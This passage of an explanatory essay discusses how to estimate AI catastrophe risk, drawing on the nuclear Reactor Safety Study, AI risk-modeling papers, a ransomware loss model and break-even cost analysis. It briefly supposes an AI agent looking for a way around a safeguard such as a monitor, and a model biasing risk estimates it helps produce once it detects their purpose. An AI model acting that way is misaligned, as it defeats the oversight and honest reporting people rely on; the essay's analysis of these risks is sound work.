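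A forecaster who treats every safe year as proof that the warnings worked has made a claim that no evidence could count against. To avoid this, forecasters can say in advance how much they expect particular precautions to help and what they expect to see along the way. For instance, if companies slow down and no takeover happens, that won't test Christiano's estimate of even odds, because it assumed the fastest possible development. But people could see whether AI research had been automated, the first step in his account, well before they could judge his estimate of a takeover.

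## Estimating narrower risks and making decisions

Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction, but people can estimate narrower risks, such as how much AI adds to yearly losses from ransomware. They can also make some decisions without knowing the total risk. The best precedent for estimating the risk of a disaster with no track record comes from nuclear engineers, who estimated how likely a reactor meltdown was before any commercial reactor of the kind they studied had melted down.

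### How engineers put a number on meltdowns

In the late 1940s, experts at the US Atomic Energy Commission thought they could estimate the damage from a reactor accident but not its probability. *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016) describes how the commission's advisers relied instead on an empty zone around each reactor. The zone's radius in miles was 0.01 times the square root of the reactor's power in kilowatts, so a 250-megawatt reactor needed a radius of five miles.

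In 1953 a statistician at General Electric, which ran the Hanford weapons reactors, proposed estimating the probability of each small failure that could lead to a disaster and combining the results. Eight months later the company concluded that it couldn't get realistic figures. Its staff had trouble imagining every path to failure, the failure data didn't suit the method, and neither the statisticians nor the engineers understood both the reactors and the statistics.

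By the 1970s, engineers had fault trees, which came out of missile development. They also had more computing power and operating data, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. The study traced how reactor fuel could overheat and radioactivity could escape, then combined the failure rates of the equipment involved. A separate appendix dealt with single causes that disable several safeguards at once, a problem that a race between AI developers also creates.

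The study estimated the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Reactors of this type had run for about 200 reactor-years without a meltdown. That record could rule out only rates above about 1.5% a year, since a 1.5% rate would still leave a 5% chance of no meltdown in 200 reactor-years. The study's estimate was 300 times lower than 1.5%, so most of the reassurance came from its model rather than the operating record.

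Critics objected most to the study's confidence in its probabilities, which it gave an error range of a factor of five in each direction. The physicist Harold Lewis chaired the official review, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978). He said on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that his group had no reason to think the risk was overstated or understated, but was sure that the study "greatly understated the uncertainty". *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, by the firm Science Applications, found that the study's average risk was probably 12 times too high and its error bars 13 times too small.

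In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and accepted the criticism of the study's absolute risk figures. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted after a small coolant leak and operator errors. The study had warned that small leaks were more likely than large ones and that human error mattered, so the accident restored much of the study's credibility.

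Three Mile Island supported the study's account of how reactors could fail more than its estimate of how likely a meltdown was. US plants had run for roughly 400 reactor-years by then. At the estimated rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, the chance of a meltdown in that time was about 2%, or about 10% at the top of the stated error range. The comparison is rough because only part of the core melted, but it suggests that a model can include the right weaknesses and still underestimate the total risk.

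### What AI lacks

Nuclear engineers had three advantages that people assessing AI mostly don't have:

| | Reactors in 1975 | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Known components | equipment with separate functions, which engineers could study piece by piece | a neural network doesn't divide neatly into parts with their own failure rates |
| Failure data | records of how often equipment failed | few serious incidents, mostly involving models that developers have since replaced |
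| Bounded designs | large water-cooled reactors of types already running | new abilities, tools and uses with each release |

The study met the last condition more easily by leaving out gas-cooled and breeder reactors, which were not expected to matter much that decade. But a risk assessment of AI that left out next year's models would miss most of what people worry about.

AI systems can also develop new ways to fail. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) compares assessing an AI system to modeling "a control system whose logic could spontaneously rewrite itself during operation". Unlike a valve, an AI agent might look for a way around a safeguard such as a monitor. Its failure rate in ordinary use would then be a poor guide to its failure rate when a safeguard blocks its goal.

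Access controls, network barriers and shutdown procedures are ordinary engineering, and a developer can test how often they fail. The nuclear methods should work better for these safeguards than for the model they surround, provided the tests include an adversary trying to get past them.

Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They recommended ten for AI companies to consider but excluded those meant for hardware reliability. They thought fault trees might be too simple on their own, because an AI catastrophe could involve economic and political events as well as technical failures. One of the ten is bow tie analysis, which uses a diagram with the causes of an accident on one side, its consequences on the other, and the measures meant to prevent the accident or limit the damage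 in between.

Wisakanto and colleagues adapt the nuclear approach more directly. Assessors start from a system's capabilities, specialist knowledge, what it has access to and the parts of society it could affect. They trace pathways between the system and possible harms, working in both directions. They record their evidence and assumptions, then place each risk in one band for likelihood and another for severity. Each band perhaps covers a factor of ten. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

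Bands avoid false precision, but they widen quickly when multiplied. Suppose an accident has a 0.1% to 1% chance of happening and would kill 1 million to 10 million people. The expected number of deaths ranges from 1,000 to 100,000. Bands can also hide progress. A safeguard that cut the probability from 0.8% to 0.3% would remove more than half the risk without changing its band.

### A ransomware model in numbers

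*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk modeling as building detailed scenarios and estimating the likelihood and severity of their steps. This method suits cybercrime better than an AI takeover, because cybercrime already happens and its victims report some of their losses. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), points out that numerical predictions are easier to prove wrong than ones that use words like "significantly".

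Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine such models, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by governments. Their worked example concerns skilled criminal groups that attack small companies with ransomware. They first estimated the yearly losses without any useful help from AI:

| Factor | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
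| Criminal groups | 10 | skilled groups of about ten people each |
| Attacks per group per year | 200 | three rough calculations gave 150, 350 and 400 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 6.4% | the product of the chances of all the necessary steps |
| Loss per successful attack | $0.8 million | $165,000 in ransom and $650,000 in recovery costs |

Multiplying the four numbers gives 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year. The ransom figure is an average over all victims, including those who refuse to pay. About 30% of victims pay, at about $550,000 each.

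Choosing these inputs takes a lot of judgment. For the number of attacks, Murray and colleagues chose 200 because they had more trust in the calculation based on how much work a group can handle than in the other two calculations. Their plausible range is 75 to 500 attacks, and changing this input alone would move the total from about $38 million to $256 million.

They also checked the result against outside data. The ten groups would collect about $21 million a year in ransoms. If everyone in the business earned about as much per person as members of these groups, ransoms worldwide would total about $600 million a year, compared with a published figure of $813 million for 2024. The two figures are reassuringly close, but the comparison relies on a guess that about 3,000 people work in the business. It also doesn't test the recovery costs, which make up most of the losses.

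To add AI, Murray and colleagues asked how each factor would change if the attackers had unrestricted access to a model that could solve particular tasks on two hacking benchmarks. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached gave estimates for this scenario. For all nine scenarios, they also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five different imaginary experts. These are the simulated experts' results for the ransomware scenario:

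| AI available to the attackers | Low estimate (5th percentile) | Most likely | High estimate (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models of October 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| A model that solves the hardest tasks they used | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

AI has improved a great deal since October 2025, so the second row is probably closer to the situation in late 2026. The $103 million in the first row is almost the same as the figure without AI, but AI could still add risk, because $103 million is only the peak of a very lopsided distribution. The expected loss is higher because of the small chance of losses above $1 billion.

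The human experts expected AI to increase the losses much more than the simulated experts did, in some cases over ten times as much. The two groups mostly agreed about the chance that each step of an attack would succeed, but the simulated experts gave figures up to 70% lower for quantities such as the number of attackers. These differences matter because the factors are multiplied together. If AI raised each of the four factors by half, the losses would be about five times as large.

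In two of the nine scenarios, the October 2025 models appeared to reduce the losses. The simulated experts thought that unreliable AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, which is plausible. But they also gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, and cutting off the high end of a lopsided range lowers its average. Some of the apparent benefit therefore came from how the simulated experts expressed their uncertainty.

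Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. The model is more useful for locating disagreements, since an expert who rejects the total can say which factor they think is wrong. It also covers only a small part of AGI risk, so adding up estimates for nine kinds of cyberattack wouldn't produce a p(doom). Even the high estimate of $2.9 billion is far below the Delphi study's $100 billion threshold for catastrophic harm.

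### Thresholds and the unsettled questions

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) uses Bayesian networks to judge whether a threat has crossed a threshold that should trigger a response, such as an audit or a pause in deployment. The networks include defenses as well as attackers' abilities. If AI made phishing emails more convincing and also made filters better at catching them, the network could show the combined effect, whereas a test of the AI's writing would show only that the emails had become more convincing.

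A rule with a numerical threshold has to specify which estimate to use, or people can still disagree about whether the threshold has been crossed. Suppose a rule requires a pause if the yearly chance of a $1 billion AI-enabled attack is above 1%, and a model gives a central estimate of 0.5% with an upper bound of 3%. A developer using the central estimate would continue, but a regulator using the upper bound would order a pause.

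The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is even less specific. Signatories that provide the most advanced models agree to estimate and model systemic risks. Measure 3.3 calls for "state of the art" methods but doesn't define them, and according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), there is no consensus on what those methods are. Two developers could therefore both follow the Code and produce results that can't be compared.

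That paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modeling and governance. It concentrates on misuse and some kinds of loss of control, and it leaves these questions open:

- **Structure.** Experts disagree about whether fault trees, Bayesian networks or something else suits each risk. Most current models also treat their inputs as independent, even though an AI's abilities tend to improve together.
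- **Change over time.** Most models describe one attack against fixed defenses, but attackers and defenders adapt to each other. Adding those reactions requires more numbers that nobody has measured.
- **Evidence.** Benchmarks show whether an AI system has an ability, not how often people will use it to do harm. As criminals adopt AI, data on attacks without it will also become scarce, and with them the baseline for measuring its effect.
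- **Validation.** With no past AI catastrophes to check a model against, it's unclear what evidence would be good enough to justify using it.
- **Responsibility.** The participants discussed who should build the models, who should check them and how much to publish. Detailed scenarios could help attackers, but secret ones are hard for outsiders to challenge.

Another problem with simulated experts is that AI is being used to estimate the danger from AI. A model might bias the estimates if it detected their purpose. Even if it didn't bias them deliberately, it could underestimate abilities that its training data don't describe.

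The participants came closest to agreeing that the field needs several models rather than one. Two models might give very different yearly losses but rank the same three safeguards in the same order, which is enough to choose a safeguard. Judging whether a risk exceeds a threshold is harder because it depends on the size of the estimate. The workshop paper suggests that most models' totals may be lower bounds, since they cover only some of the ways things could go wrong. If so, an estimate above the threshold is a good reason to act, but one below it is weak evidence that the risk is acceptable.

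### Break-even risk

Many decisions need only a rough idea of the total risk. A safety measure is worth its cost, on average, if the cost is less than the expected loss it prevents. Rearranging that gives the lowest risk at which the measure pays for itself:

risk > cost ÷ (share of risk removed × loss)

Suppose a measure costs $1 trillion and would remove 10% of the risk of human extinction. Valuing 8 billion lives at $1 million each makes the loss $8,000 trillion. The break-even risk is 1 ÷ (0.1 × 8,000) = 0.00125, or 0.125%. Anyone who puts the risk above that, whether at 1% or 50%, should favor the measure. Valuing each life more highly, or giving any value to future generations, would lower the break-even risk.

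In the adversarial collaboration, the concerned group put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the median skeptic put it at 0.12%. If the measure's effect lasted until 2100 and every existential catastrophe cost $8,000 trillion, the concerned group should easily accept the measure, and the median skeptic should narrowly decline it. If the measure cost $900 billion, the break-even risk would be about 0.11%, so both should accept it despite their 170-fold disagreement. The skeptics should also accept it at the original price if we use their mean estimate, 0.46%, instead of their median.

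The loss has to match the outcome in the forecast. A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity costs $800 trillion on the same assumptions, which raises the break-even risk to 1.25%. The LEAP experts' forecast for an AI-caused catastrophe exceeds that by 2050, at 2%, but is only 0.3% by 2030. A measure that worked only until 2030 would therefore fail the test, even though a longer-lasting one with the same price and effect would pass.

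These are the break-even risks for extinction at other costs and levels of effectiveness:

| Cost | Removes 10% of the risk | Removes 1% | Removes 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 0.0125% | 0.125% | 1.25% |
| $1 trillion | 0.125% | 1.25% | 12.5% |
| $10 trillion | 1.25% | 12.5% | never worth it |

Break-even analysis shows how low a forecaster's probability estimate could be before a restriction stopped making sense. It doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that a forecaster's hunch can't justify restricting what people do.

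### When the effect is unknown too

The table also shows that uncertainty about a measure's effect can matter as much as uncertainty about the risk. People argue much more about whether p(doom) is 1% or 10% than about whether a particular law would remove 1% or 10% of that risk.

If a measure's effect is uncertain, the calculation should use the average effect. A measure with an even chance of removing 20% of the risk or none of it has the same break-even risk as one that certainly removes 10%. Measures can also backfire, for example by moving development to less careful companies. If a measure has a 50% chance of reducing the risk by 20%, a 30% chance of doing nothing and a 20% chance of increasing the risk by 20%, the average reduction is 0.5 × 20% − 0.2 × 20% = 6%. The break-even risk for a $1 trillion measure then rises from 0.125% to about 0.21%.

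This shortcut fails when the measure works best in the worlds that need it least. That seems likely for some safety research, which may succeed only if alignment is fairly easy. Imagine two equally likely worlds:

| | Extinction risk | Share the measure removes | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is easy | 0.1% | 19% | 0.019 percentage points |
| Alignment is hard | 1.9% | 1% | 0.019 percentage points |
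| Average | 1% | 10% | 0.019 percentage points |

Multiplying the average risk by the average effect gives a risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points, worth $8 trillion. The true average reduction is 0.019 points, worth about $1.5 trillion. A measure costing $2 trillion would therefore seem worthwhile under the first calculation but cost about $0.5 trillion more than its benefits are worth.

Sometimes it's better to test a measure before deciding whether to adopt it. Suppose the extinction risk is 0.1%, and a $1 trillion measure is equally likely to remove 20% of that risk or none of it. Adopting it now would prevent an expected loss of $0.8 trillion, which is less than it costs. But if a $50 billion trial could show whether the measure works, the government could adopt it only if it does. Half the time, the government would then spend $1 trillion to prevent an expected loss of $1.6 trillion,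 a gain of $0.6 trillion. The average gain would be $0.25 trillion after paying for the trial.

Waiting for the results also has a cost. If the risk is 1% and a year's delay means the measure removes 8% of it instead of 10%, the delay costs 0.02 × 0.01 × $8,000 trillion = $1.6 trillion. The trial would have to be worth more than that to justify waiting.

Delaying AI itself would also delay its benefits. If a pause costs $1 trillion directly and another $3 trillion in lost medicines and economic growth, the break-even risk quadruples to 0.5%. A pause might also raise the extinction risk from other causes, such as a pandemic that better AI would have stopped. An increase of 0.05 percentage points would be equivalent to another $4 trillion in costs, which brings the break-even risk to 1%. The people who give AI extinction a 0.38% chance and those who give it 3% should then disagree about the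 pause, and a more accurate estimate of the total risk would be valuable.

### Expected value, limits and scenarios

Break-even analysis is a form of expected value reasoning, which multiplies each outcome by its probability. Gowers uses expected value reasoning to ask whether mathematicians should work on AI safety, as his fellow mathematician Jacob Tsimerman has decided to do. If they could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, he writes, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million.

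The calculation is correct if 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point, such as a fall from 10% to 9.9%. If it means a thousandth of the existing risk, a 10% risk falls to 9.99%, and the expected number of lives saved is about 830,000. Either reduction would justify the work of a few hundred mathematicians, but nobody can measure an effect this small. If the true reduction were a thousand times smaller than a tenth of a percentage point, the work would save about 8,300 lives in expectation, and nobody could distinguish the two cases with the evidence available today.

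When the stakes are very large, expected-value reasoning can make almost any project that claims to reduce the risk of extinction look worthwhile, since lowering that risk by one in a billion saves eight lives in expectation. One sensible response is to compare projects with one another rather than with doing nothing, because the same people and money could go to a project whose effect is better understood.

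A fixed limit avoids some of these calculations by ruling out any risk above a certain level, whatever the benefits. Treaties treat biological and chemical weapons roughly this way. A limit is easier to enforce than a weighing of risks and benefits, and a company that sets one in advance will find it harder to justify an exception when a valuable product is ready. But applying a limit on the probability of disaster requires estimating the absolute size of the risk, which was the weakest part of the Reactor Safety Study. The limit also has to cover the whole industry, since 20 developers who each met a 0.1% limit could together run a risk of about 2%. A risk model can't determine where the limit should be, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission left that judgment to a broader part of society than the people who did the study.

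Harford's more basic objection to p(doom) is that a forecast can be accurate and still useless. He takes an example from the scenario planner Kees van der Heijden. A leading maker of mainframe computers had carefully forecast world demand for computing power, measured in millions of instructions per second. The forecast might have been perfect, but it didn't tell the company what to build, because the company hadn't thought seriously about whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles.

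In the same way, an accurate p(doom) of 10% wouldn't tell a government whether to spend money on pandemic defenses or on inspecting AI labs. For that, it needs to know how each measure would perform on different pathways. The figures in this example are invented:

| Share of risk removed | AI takeover | Engineered pandemic | Seizure of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic defenses | 2% | 30% | 0% |
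| Limiting access to the strongest models | 5% | 25% | −15% |
| Outside inspection of AI labs | 12% | 10% | 12% |

Inspections remove at least 10% of the risk on every pathway. If they cost $1 trillion, they are worth it whenever the total extinction risk is above 0.125%, however that risk is divided among the three pathways. Pandemic defenses do better than inspections only if engineered pandemics make up more than about 35% of the total risk, assuming the other two pathways are equally likely. Limiting access could backfire because it makes a seizure of power more likely.

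Two people who put p(doom) at 1% and 30% could therefore agree on which measure to try first, and Harford has good reason to doubt that exchanging p(doom) estimates is the best way to start a policy conversation. But planning with scenarios still requires probabilities. The mainframe company had to judge how likely laptops were to win before deciding how many factories to convert, and a government that prefers inspections has to decide whether they are worth $1 trillion. Someone who puts the total extinction risk at 0.01% should reject them at that price, even if they are the best measure in the table.
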